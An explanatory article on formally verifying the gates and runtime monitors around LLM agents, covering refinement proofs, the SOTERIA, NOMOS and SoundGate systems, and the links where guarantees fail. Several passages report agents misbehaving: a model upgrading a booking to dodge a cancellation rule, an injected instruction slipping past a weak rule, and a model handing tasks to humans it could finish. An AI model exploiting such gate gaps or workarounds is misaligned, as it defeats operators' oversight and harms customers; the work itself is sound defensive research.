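# The gap between specified and implemented safety guarantees in agent scaffolds

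## What does it mean to verify an agent scaffold?

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model by itself produces only text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file, running a command or refunding a customer. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software, or a description of it, always meets a stated requirement. Verifying an agent scaffold means proving that it can never carry out certain actions, whatever the model proposes.

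Several research groups published proofs of this kind in 2026. They usually cover a set of rules or a simplified description of the scaffold. But what happens to a customer's booking also depends on the code that runs, the programs it calls, and changes in the outside world. A forbidden action can therefore happen even if the proof is correct.

### From text to tool call

Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. To use one, the model emits a structured request that names the tool and supplies the arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models. The developer's code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model.

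*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, gives the loop as a short algorithm. The scaffold, which the paper calls a harness, starts with a history containing only the task. It sends the history and the list of tools to the model. If the response contains no tool call, the scaffold returns it as the final answer. Otherwise it executes the requested tools, appends their outputs to the history and calls the model again.

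Before an action proposed by the model can run, it passes through ordinary code. The control plane is the part of the scaffold that decides at this point whether, when and with what permissions the action runs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists the controls a scaffold may apply here: permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval. A gate is code that allows, refuses or holds a proposed action, and an approval gate holds it until a person decides. Coding agents commonly have an approval gate that requires the user's approval before the agent touches files outside the working directory or runs a command that is not on an approved list.

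Real scaffolds combine several such mechanisms. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has a registry that passes each tool call to its handler, surrounded by separate layers that deal with approval, dangerous commands, stale reads, runaway loops and cancellation. The control plane is also only part of the scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, counts the control loop, tool definitions, state management and the strategy for filling the model's context as scaffold code. A proof about a gate doesn't cover these parts unless someone has explicitly included them.

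Some tool calls never reach the developer's gate as proposals. Anthropic runs web search and certain kinds of code execution on its own servers, and these calls normally finish before the response arrives.

### A rule and its parts

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, contains a good example of a property worth proving. Its written policy for a fictional airline forbids the agent from canceling a trip if the passenger has already flown any portion of it, and requires the agent to transfer the customer instead. According to the policy, the airline's API, the interface through which software changes bookings, does not check the cancellation rules, so a call to cancel a partly flown trip succeeds.

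*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verifying agents' plans, turns this into a rule about order, written as a logical formula over the record of tool calls. The rule is that an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a check shows that no flight in it has been flown. The benchmark's policy has further conditions, such as those about insurance and the 24 hours after booking, which this example leaves out.

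A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a proposed action and the recorded state, such as "The log contains an earlier check on this reservation, with the result 'not flown'". A predicate that must be true before a tool runs is a precondition of that tool, and one that the scaffold may assume afterwards is a postcondition. Together they make up the tool contract. He et al. give the example of a payment tool that requires a positive amount and a valid payment method as its precondition, and returns a confirmation number as its postcondition. A gate can enforce a precondition by refusing the call, but a postcondition is an assumption about somebody else's software.

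An invariant is a predicate that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds in every reachable state. For the airline, it might be that every cancellation in the log follows a clean check on the same reservation. An empty log satisfies this trivially. Only adding a cancellation could break it, and the gate adds one only when the precondition is true. This short proof is complete, but it covers only the log.

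A specification is the formal statement of what must hold, including assumptions about the environment. Rules about order are often written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as **G** ("at every moment") and **F** ("at some later moment") to ordinary logic. The airline rule becomes **G**(cancel ⇒ checked), which means that at every moment, if a cancellation happens, a clean check has already happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of specification, verification and enforcement, found that temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of 38 studies.

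### What the proof tools deliver

Automated provers such as Dafny take a program annotated with preconditions, postconditions and invariants and search for proofs that these conditions hold. The prover either proves that they hold for every possible input or lists the ones it could not prove. An unproved condition may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover.

Model checking explores the states of a mathematical model, usually a finite one. It either shows that no run of the model breaks the rule or produces a concrete run that does, which makes it very useful for finding design mistakes. Its drawback is that the number of states tends to grow very quickly as plans get longer.

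With a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a program writes the proof and a small trusted kernel checks each step. The resulting theorem covers only the definitions the user wrote.

None of these tools needs to predict the language model's behavior. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the model as a procedure with an empty body, which may return any action of the right type. The prover must then establish that the scaffold enforces its policy for every such action, so the theorem holds whether the model is hostile or just makes mistakes. This only works for rules about actions and recorded state. A proof of this kind cannot establish whether the agent lied to the passenger about the refund, because that depends on the meaning of its words.

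### Refinement

Most of these proofs concern an abstract model, a simplified mathematical description of the scaffold. In the airline's abstract model a reservation might consist of two facts, checked or unchecked and cancelled or not. The real scaffold has a database, network timeouts and retries. Refinement is a proof that every behaviour of the code is one the abstract model allows, and its basic picture is a square:

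```
model:   state A  --- permitted step --->  state A'
            |                                 |
         matches                           matches
            |                                 |
code:    state C  ---- actual step ----->  state C'
```

The proof starts by defining which code states match which model states. Moon and Varshney's version then requires proving three things. First, the starting states of the code and the model match. Second, from any matching pair of states, for every step the code can take, the model has a permitted step for the same proposed action, with a matching external effect and a matching end state. Third, if the model's step obeys the model's policy, the code's step obeys the code's policy. A refusal counts as a step with no external effect. By induction, every run of the code, however long, has a matching run of the model, so the safety proof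 for the model carries over to the code.

Suppose the code loses its log in a crash and then sends an old cancellation again. The model permits no matching step from "unchecked" to "cancelled", so the proof fails at that point, provided that the formal description of the code includes crashes. Engineers can instead use conformance testing, which takes less work than a proof. They run the code and the abstract model on the same inputs and compare the results. This gives evidence about the inputs they tried.

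Each step of the code must have a matching step in the model, but the model may permit steps that the code never takes. A gate that refuses every cancellation is therefore a valid refinement.

### Safety and liveness

That oddity reflects the general distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite record is enough to show a violation, such as a cancellation with no check before it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as that every passenger entitled to a cancellation gets one. No finite record can refute it, since the cancellation might still come.

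Most proofs about gates cover only safety. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the approval and cancellation features of agent frameworks, explicitly limits its contract to "safety clauses only" and omits any liveness guarantee that each held action eventually gets a decision. This seems reasonable, because a gate can withhold an action but cannot make a person answer. Liveness has to be proved separately. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), on proof checking while agents run, treats refinement, the preservation of invariants and "inevitable service" as distinct obligations, and the last depends on conditions such as fair scheduling and a cooperative environment.

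He and colleagues check some liveness properties by examining the agent's whole plan before it starts. One of their rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate that checks one call at a time can block a premature write, but it cannot make the agent perform the later read.

### Before, during and after the action

Dantas and colleagues divide the field into three stages. Specification turns a human requirement into a formal property, verification determines whether the agent's plan satisfies it, and enforcement covers what happens when the plan does not. They also sort the studies by when checking happens. Checking before execution (15 of the 38 studies) can stop an irreversible mistake, but it needs the complete plan, and many agents plan as they go. Checking during execution (8 studies) can handle improvised plans but cannot account for actions the model has not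 yet proposed. Checking after execution (6 studies) is useful for audits and learning but comes too late to prevent mistakes. The remaining studies have no defined time for checking.

A verified scaffold spans the categories in this scheme. Its developers prove properties of the gate in advance, without a particular plan to examine, and the gate then checks each action as it arrives. The survey is mainly about whether a plan obeys a rule, while verifying a scaffold means establishing whether the software would stop a plan that breaks the rule.

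### The links between proof and outcome

For the airline rule to hold in the world, and not only in a theorem, seven things have to be right.

1. The written policy must express what the airline wants. The earlier *τ-bench* (2024) tells the agent to refuse if any segment is "already used", while its successor refers to any portion "already flown". For a passenger who missed the first flight, those could be different answers.
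2. The formula must express the policy. If it demands an earlier check but omits that the check must concern the same reservation, a check on a stranger's trip will satisfy it, and the proof will still go through. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, names "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as a remaining risk and relies on human review against it.
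3. The gate code must do what the formula requires. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a set of Rocq proofs about governed AI systems, states the condition plainly: if the running system deviates from the formal model, the guarantees do not transfer. Even a proof about source code stops short of the machine code that an unverified compiler produces from it.
4. Every relevant action must pass through the gate before it takes effect, a condition known as complete mediation. Khan puts the moment of effect at the point past which the tool cannot revoke the action on its own. A second tool that edits bookings directly, or a shell with the database password, would leave the gate working and useless.
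5. The gate and the program that acts must read the command in the same way. When two programs read the same input as different instructions, the result is a parser differential. A typed reservation number leaves little room for one. A shell command, which is free text for another program to interpret, leaves a great deal.
6. What the gate checked must still be true when the action happens. The check at 9:50 finds an unflown trip, the flight leaves at 10:15, and a supervisor approves the cancellation at 10:40. This is a check-to-use race, also called time-of-check to time-of-use or TOCTOU. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) carries the idea over from file systems, where an attacker swaps a file between the permission check and the opening. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes the same interval between the certification of an agent's action and its execution.
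7. The recorded state must agree with the world. The gate has access to a database entry and not to the aircraft. If departures reach the database an hour late, the check was wrong from the start, and no amount of speed afterwards would help. State drift is the growing difference between the state a gate has on record and the real one.

A guarantee about the outcome needs all seven links. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. A long list of such components is acceptable as long as someone has documented and maintained it. Most of the links, however, fail without an error message. Moon and Varshney trace failures of a deployed system to three sources: a refinement proof that does not go through, an effect that bypasses the modelled interface, and a policy that does not capture what its writers intended. The prover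 reports an error only for the first.

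## What does a proof about the rules establish?

The airline rule in the previous section comes from SOTERIA, which He and colleagues use to prove that no way of carrying out an agent's plan violates any formula in a given set. The proofs do not establish whether the formulas match the airline's written policy. People and language models have to determine that by reading, and researchers have begun to measure how often they make mistakes.

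### The plan as a graph

SOTERIA has a language model write its plan in a small Python-like language. The plan describes a guarded transition system, a directed graph whose nodes are stages of a procedure and whose edges carry at most one tool call each. Each edge has a guard, a condition on the data collected so far, and the agent may follow the edge only if the guard is true. The graph ends in accepting nodes, where the task is complete, and halting nodes, where the agent stops because it cannot safely continue.

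The paper's running example is a plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123":

```
LOOKUP        resv = Get-Resv(rid)               -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs  = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)   -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                          -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     res  = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)    -> DONE
```

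DONE is an accepting node and NOT_PERMITTED is a halting node. This simplified example has two rules: the agent must check that no flight in the reservation has been flown, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The plan enforces the 24-hour rule but omits the check for flown flights.

Plans cannot contain loops, which keeps the number of paths finite. A plan can call sub-plans, such as a standard procedure for refunds. SOTERIA verifies each sub-plan separately and then treats it like a tool, using only its precondition and postcondition.

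### What the verifier knows at each node

For every node s, SOTERIA computes a symbolic state Σ(s), a predicate that describes all the combinations of variable values a run could have when it reaches s. To carry Σ(s) along an edge, the verifier adds the edge's guard and the postcondition of the tool called on that edge. Where several edges meet at a node, it joins their predicates with "or". At CHECK_RULES, for instance, the symbolic state consists of the postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff, and at DO_CANCEL it also includes hrs ≤ 24. These predicates don't refer to any particular reservation, so whatever the verifier proves from them holds for all reservations.

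SOTERIA then passes three kinds of question to Dafny, the automated prover.

The check of tool contracts asks whether every call meets its tool's precondition. For a call to tool a with arguments v, from node s under guard g, Dafny must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v)

where P_a is the precondition. Everything known at that point has to imply it.

The check of progress asks whether the plan can get stuck. Some combination of values must satisfy Σ(s), or else no run can ever reach the node. The guards on the outgoing edges must also cover every case:

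Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

CHECK_RULES passes because every number is either at most 24 or greater than 24. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "greater than 24", neither condition would cover a booking made exactly 24 hours ago, and Dafny would reject the plan.

Checking policy compliance requires a history, because rules about order concern earlier calls and the variables hold only current values. The verifier therefore keeps extra records, called ghost state, that exist only in the proof. These include a step counter that increases with each action and, for every tool mentioned in a formula, a log of each call's step, arguments and result. Another record tracks which tools' outputs went into each variable, to support rules about where data comes from, such as a rule that a refund amount must come from a reservation lookup.

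### Why the faulty plan fails

He and colleagues write the airline rule as a formula over the calls in the log:

∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be a call c′ to the flown-status check that came before c, concerned the same reservation and returned "true". This is the earlier **G**(cancel ⇒ checked) with the meaning of "checked" written out. The translation into Dafny is mechanical. "For every call" becomes "for every entry in that tool's log", and "came before" becomes a comparison of step numbers:

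```
for every entry i in the Cancel-Resv log
  there is an entry j in the No-Flown log such that
      j.step   <  i.step
      j.rid    =  i.rid
      j.result =  true
```

Dafny has to prove this assertion at every terminal node, for every path that leads there. The path to DONE passes through DO_CANCEL, so the cancellation log has an entry. No path calls No-Flown, so its log is empty and no j exists. The assertion fails, and SOTERIA returns the plan to the language model with a message identifying the violated formula. The same assertion holds trivially on the path to NOT_PERMITTED, since nothing was cancelled.

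To be repaired, the plan has to call No-Flown and cancel only if the result is "true". Adding the call alone would not be enough, because Dafny also checks the case where No-Flown returns "false".

The planner had eight retries in the main experiments. If none of them produces a fully verified plan, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified one.

### The runtime monitor

A proof about a plan is of little use if the agent ignores the plan. The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model, and in SOTERIA's usual mode the plan only guides it. SOTERIA therefore puts a gate, called the SpecMonitor, in front of the tools.

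The monitor keeps a trace of all completed calls. When the agent proposes a new call, the monitor checks the tool's precondition, provisionally adds the call to the trace and evaluates the formulas that the call could break. If any of these formulas is false, the monitor blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. For example, an agent that tries to cancel a reservation too early is told that it must first call No-Flown on the same reservation. This requires no theorem prover, because the trace contains actual values that the monitor can search.

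After a tool runs, the monitor compares its result with the postcondition. If, for example, Cancel-Resv returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled", the contract was wrong, and SOTERIA aborts the task because the plan's proof relied on that contract. The abort prevents further steps but does not undo the call. At the end of the task, the monitor also checks liveness rules, such as the one about reading files back.

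A stricter mode allows only the calls that a fully verified plan contains at the current node. It would stop an agent about to cancel RES123 from looking up a second reservation, even though the lookup is harmless.

### What the experiments measured

The evaluation used 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. He and colleagues ran them with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared SOTERIA with an agent that had no guardrail and with three existing systems. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against written rules.

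SOTERIA reached 100% conformance on every benchmark with every model, and no baseline exceeded 93%. However, an agent can score high on conformance without being useful. AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini scored 93% on Toolathlon without completing a single task free of violations.

"Conformance" means that a task's trace violates none of the 98 formulas that He and colleagues wrote for the three benchmarks. The monitor enforces these same formulas, so a perfect score on rules about order follows from the design, as long as the monitor works and every call goes through it. The result is more informative about liveness rules, which a gate cannot enforce by blocking. He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones while they audited the results, so the measure of conformance changed during the study.

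In *NOMOS*, a study of gates compiled from written policies, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) considered it circular to evaluate a system with the same rules it enforces. They scored their own system with a separate set of rules.

An experiment on the airline tasks shows where SOTERIA's conformance comes from. He and colleagues added its components one at a time and counted violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
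|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verification added | 10 | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 22 |
| Runtime monitor added | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plans removed only a few violations. The monitor removed the rest.

The proofs are still useful because they cover every path through the plan and every tool result that the contracts allow, including combinations that nobody would think to test. They also expose a bad plan before the agent runs any of it. A monitor that checks one call at a time may allow several irreversible steps and then block the one the agent needed to finish.

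The plan also makes the agent more likely to act. In retail tasks that required a change to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made the expected type of change only 57% of the time. It often gathered all the information and then transferred the customer to a human. With SOTERIA, it made such a change every time.

Task success is a better test of these benefits than conformance, because it also depends on the benchmark's own evaluator. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88.0% of airline tasks with SOTERIA, against 56.0% with the best baseline, and on 90.4% of retail tasks, against 46.5%. Success on Toolathlon remained low for all four models, between 9.3% and 18.6%. The advantage also seems to depend on how much planning the system is allowed. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec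 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Truthful tools and a faithful trace

The proof assumes that tools behave as their contracts specify. If No-Flown returns "true" for a trip that is half over, the formula holds and the airline cancels the trip. The monitor's postcondition check would not catch this error, because it catches results that contradict the contract, and "true" is a valid result. The formula also sets no limit on how old a check can be, so the answer may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

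The trace must also match what happened. The formulas cover only recorded calls, and a cancellation made by another route leaves no record. The trace can be wrong even when a call goes through the monitor. SOTERIA treats a network timeout as a failed call and lets the agent try again. If the airline's server had already processed the cancellation when the connection dropped, the trace would not match the database. The proofs also cover plans, not the monitor's code, so whether the code matches the formulas must be tested or proved separately.

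### From the written policy to the formula

The remaining assumption is that the formulas express what the policy means. Language models have made formulas much easier to write, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) observes, but the translation can still be wrong, and enforcement cannot restore a condition that the translation left out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses the logic language Datalog for its rules, notes that a model may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text or misstate a condition.

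The written policy may itself be incomplete, in which case even a perfect translation of it is incomplete too. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy an agent receives from the one its organization actually requires, and calls the written policy complete only if the two agree on every action in every state.

In SOTERIA, a language model drafts the contracts and formulas, and people then check them. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data had at least one formula if it could be enforced from the trace of tool calls. This took a few hours per benchmark. The airline policy needed 24 formulas, few enough for somebody else to read and criticize.

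The proviso about the trace excludes an important rule. The airline policy in τ²-Bench requires the agent to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. None of the 24 formulas contains this requirement, presumably because SOTERIA's trace records tool calls but not what the customer says. An agent could score 100% without ever asking for confirmation. Missing confirmation accounted for 61% of all blocked calls in the airline experiments of Yu and colleagues, whose gate does enforce the rule.

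Even when a policy clause has a formula, the two may differ. The policy lets a customer with travel insurance cancel if the insurance covers the reason, but SOTERIA's published formula requires only that the customer has insurance. The policy also sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount and another requires that the flight be cancelled or delayed, but neither connects the amount to the flight's status. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and satisfy both formulas.

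In one of the paper's cases, GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. SOTERIA would have blocked this run because the agent had skipped the flown-status check. But no published formula prohibits the upgrade, so an agent that did the required checks could use the same workaround and still conform.

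A prover cannot find errors like these because it checks only against the formula. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* by building 12 pairs of packages, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. One package in each pair was sound and the other was deliberately defective. All 24 passed the prover. In one defective package, an extra rule skipped the faulty code and asserted the desired result. Audits by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. That is encouraging, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval extends down to 75.8%. The same project had also accidentally defined whitespace to include only four of the 29 characters that Python counts as whitespace.

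Other systems divide the work between people and software differently. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model derive a specification from a policy and then write a checker, with a proof in the Lean proof assistant that the checker meets the specification. A person must still confirm that the specification matches the policy's text. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) goes further by deriving a new specification from each user's instruction while the agent is working. The software verifies the specification's syntax, but this does not establish that the specification captures what the user wanted. On 144 tasks, the failure rate fell from 77% to 39%, which is a large improvement but far from a guarantee.

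### Measuring the translation

NOMOS gives the most detailed measurements of how translation goes wrong. It compiles a written policy into rules for a gate. Each rule includes a predicate, the tools the rule guards and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its predicate is true.

The predicates draw on a store of facts that come only from fields in real tool results and the user's messages, so nothing the agent says can enter it. If a malicious document persuades the agent that the user has approved a payment, the gate still has no record of an approval. Because the store includes the user's messages, NOMOS can enforce the confirmation rule that SOTERIA leaves out. Each confirmation covers one attempt to change data, so the agent must ask again before a retry.

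The two systems also formalize the rule about flown flights differently. SOTERIA allows a cancellation only after a check has found no flown flights. NOMOS compiled the same policy sentence into a forbidden rule, which blocks a cancellation while the store shows a flown flight. Yu and colleagues note that a forbidden rule lets a call pass when the relevant fact is missing. Both are reasonable readings of the sentence, but if an agent never checks for flown flights, SOTERIA could block the cancellation while NOMOS allows it. How NOMOS handles that case in practice is not public, because the code that evaluates its predicates is proprietary.

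To extract the rules, NOMOS first uses ordinary software to split the policy into clauses. A language model, gemma-4-26B, then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should guard. People prepare this list in advance, and it contains 34 conditions across three domains. The model does the matching five times. Another program then compares every candidate rule with the definitions of the tools, and NOMOS keeps the candidates that win a majority vote.

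That comparison found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (36.7%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13.2%). The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. For the airline, the model applied the confirmation rule to eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. NOMOS repaired or rejected these candidates and merged duplicates, which left ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer. In a separate extraction with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all.

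A rule can work as written and still misstate the policy. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocked every change of flights or cabin for a customer with a basic economy reservation, but the policy allows such a customer to move to a better cabin on the same flights. The reference rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand contained the same mistake. Over recorded conversations, the reference rules also refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused, so comparing the two sets did not reveal the error. The team found it only when they had another language model review a sample of refusals and then checked the disputed ones against the records.

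Rules can also be too weak. In a test with a travel assistant, the policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule only checked whether the user had requested some change. The user had asked for an email, which satisfied the rule, so the gate allowed the agent to create a calendar event when a malicious instruction told it to.

Yu and colleagues can catch some of these errors by replaying the rules over old conversations. A telecom company's policy said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the reverse of what the policy required. The rule passed every structural check. In the replay, it refused 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent had made in successful conversations, and NOMOS flagged it.

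Despite these errors, the gate reduced violations of the reference rules from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's calls to change airline data, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Part of the airline reduction came from restricting the agent, which made 116 changes instead of 353, but its task success did not fall.

The figures depend heavily on how one reads and encodes the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline's initial rate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%. The retail rate under the gate was originally 3.3%, but an audit found two requirements missing from the reference rules, and adding them doubled the measured rate. Those two requirements account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations because the compiled rules also omit them.

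There are probably more such gaps. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The reference sets cover 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. If a requirement is missing from both the extracted rules and the reference set, the gate does not enforce it and the evaluation does not count violations of it.

### Consistent and safe workflows

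Some proofs about agents concern workflows rather than safety rules. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to verify workflows, which are graphs of steps, each with an instruction for the language model. Another language model reads the instructions and annotates every step with preconditions and postconditions. Lean then checks that each precondition follows from the workflow's inputs and the postconditions of earlier steps.

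The proof depends on an assumption called LLMExec: if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold. Moon and Varshney's proof, by contrast, allows the model to return any action. LLMExec can fail in practice. In one run on a bug in the Django web framework, a verified workflow accepted a fix even though tests were still failing. Wang and colleagues use a separate layer to check completed runs for such failures.

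The method is good at finding broken workflows. A typical defect is a step that needs evidence from an earlier step but has no access to the conversation where it appeared. On each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used five language models to compare three workflows that passed verification with three that failed. On difficult programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. Wang and colleagues also repaired a defect that Lean had found in one failing workflow, and GPT-5.2's score on the programming problems rose from 52% to 62%.

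The annotations were also fairly accurate. A manual review found mistakes in 36 of 1,460. Nearly all the mistakes were conditions that were too permissive, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts.

But these results measure competence. Wang and colleagues call a workflow that passes "semantically self-contained", meaning that each step receives what its annotations require. For example, an airline workflow might look up a reservation, calculate the refund and cancel the trip. Every step gets the information it needs, so the workflow can pass even if it never checks whether the passenger has already flown. Someone could add "no flight has been flown" as a precondition of the last step. Lean would then require an earlier step with that postcondition, but an instruction to the language model to "confirm that the trip is unused" would meet the requirement. Under LLMExec, the proof would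 succeed even if the model never looked at the flight records.

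## How is a proof connected to the code that runs?

A formula can match the written policy perfectly, and a proof can establish that a gate's design always enforces it, while the gate's code does something else. Engineers have four main ways to connect the design to the code. In rough order of strength, they are:

| Method | What engineers do | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance testing | Run the code and the abstract model on the same inputs and compare the results | All inputs they did not try |
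| Bounded checking of the real code | Explore everything the code can do up to a fixed size | Anything beyond that size |
| Extraction | Generate the running code from the definitions in the proof | The generator, and the handwritten code around its output |
| Refinement proof | Prove that every behaviour of the code is one the abstract model allows | The compiler and hardware, unless someone has verified them too, and the proof's assumptions about the surroundings |

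All four take the specification as given, so a gate can correctly implement a wrong rule. The order is rough because coverage also matters. A bounded check with two threads and a few requests may reveal less about a gate than millions of well-chosen tests.

SoundGate, the gate that Khan presents in *Stop Means Stop*, relies on the first two methods and documents them in unusual detail.

### The SoundGate algorithm

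Khan built SoundGate in Rust after finding that agent frameworks let other actions run while one waits for approval. SoundGate is a separate program, and a tool may act only after requesting permission from it and receiving the response "release".

Each request contains a run, a key and a flag that indicates whether a person must approve the action. For the airline, the run could be one customer's conversation and the key could be "cancel RES123". The run and the key together form the action's identity, which has to stay the same if the framework retries the action. SoundGate records which identities it has released or is holding, which ones a person has rejected, and which runs are cancelled. It goes through the following cases in order and stops at the first one that applies:

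```
run is cancelled             -> refuse as cancelled
identity already released    -> refuse as duplicate
identity already rejected    -> refuse as rejected
action needs approval        -> hold until a person decides
otherwise                    -> record as released, then release
```

When a person decides on a held action, SoundGate removes the hold. It releases the action only if the person approved it and the run is still active. Cancelling a run discards all its held actions.

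The algorithm is meant to guarantee four properties:

- SoundGate never releases an action that needs approval before somebody has decided.
- It never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
- It releases each identity at most once, so a retry cannot charge a customer twice.
- After a run is cancelled, it refuses everything the run submits, including late requests from threads that are still working.

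These properties depend on the developer supplying good keys. If every retry gets a new key, SoundGate treats each retry as a new action, and the third property no longer prevents a double charge. If two different actions share a key, SoundGate rejects the second as a duplicate. The proofs take the keys as given, so they cannot reveal either mistake.

### What Khan proved about the model

Khan used three tools on abstract models of the algorithm. The first was Verus, a prover for Rust programs. Khan wrote a model whose steps mirror the real code line by line, and Verus proved the model's safety properties for requests that arrive one at a time. The proof does not cover the standard library's collections, which the real gate uses to store its records.

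Requests to a real gate can also arrive at the same time. For these cases Khan wrote a specification in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and permitted steps, and checked it with the model checker TLC. The largest search covered every order of requests, decisions, cancellations and closures for four runs and three keys. It took about 29 minutes and visited 74,805,201 distinct states without finding a violation. TLC identifies each state by a short fingerprint, so it can miss a state whose fingerprint matches another's. TLC's estimate of the probability of such a collision was 0.18%.

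A search of this size cannot rule out a fault that needs more runs or keys. Khan therefore used TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, to prove an invariant for any number of them. The invariant has three parts:

- No identity is both released and rejected.
- No held identity has a decision yet.
- A closed run has no records of individual actions.

The last part is there because SoundGate deletes the records of finished runs to save memory. Deleting them could be dangerous, since they show which actions SoundGate has already released. SoundGate stays safe by rejecting every request from a closed run before looking up the action's identity. TLAPS verified all 68 steps of the proof.

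Khan warns against counting these results as independent confirmations, since they all concern the same abstract design. The results also do not establish whether the Rust code follows that design.

### Twelve million comparisons

To test the code, Khan transcribed the steps of the Verus model into an executable program and gave it the same random sequences of operations as the real gate. After each operation, the test compared their verdicts and recorded states. It ran 200,000 sequences totaling 12 million operations and found no differences.

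This result puts a statistical limit on how often the two can differ. Suppose that the code and the model disagree on a random operation with probability p. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent operations is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p were as large as 3/n, this chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A tester who sees no disagreement can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 12 million operations, the limit is 1 in 4 million.

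The limit applies only to operations drawn in the same way as the test's. Khan's sequences used eight runs and six keys, which gives 48 identities. This is sensible because with so few identities, the sequences often resubmit an action or reuse a key. But suppose the code made a mistake only when it held a thousand actions at once. The test could never reach that state, so p would be zero in the test even if the mistake happened every day at a busy airline. An attacker can also look for the inputs that random tests rarely produce.

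The calculation also treats operations as independent, although each one in a sequence depends on the state left by earlier ones. Counting whole sequences is safer. By the same rule, fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 sequences of this kind would contain a disagreement.

A case with two runs and two keys is small enough to test without sampling. The gate then has 729 reachable states, with 20 possible operations in each. Khan ran all 14,580 combinations on the real code, and every result matched the model.

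To test whether the exhaustive comparison would have detected errors in the gate, Khan planted five faults, such as swapped verdicts and a weakened check for cancelled runs. The comparison detected four. The fifth matters only if a decision and a cancellation arrive at the same time, which cannot happen in this comparison because it performs one operation after another.

### Checking the real code

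Khan caught the fifth fault with Loom, a tool that runs a small Rust program in every order its threads could take turns. Three Loom tests made two threads compete for access to the deployed gate. In one test, two people decide about the same held action at once, and exactly one decision may release it. None of the tests found a violation in the unaltered gate. Unlike the TLC search, these tests ran the actual Rust code, but they covered only two threads and a few operations.

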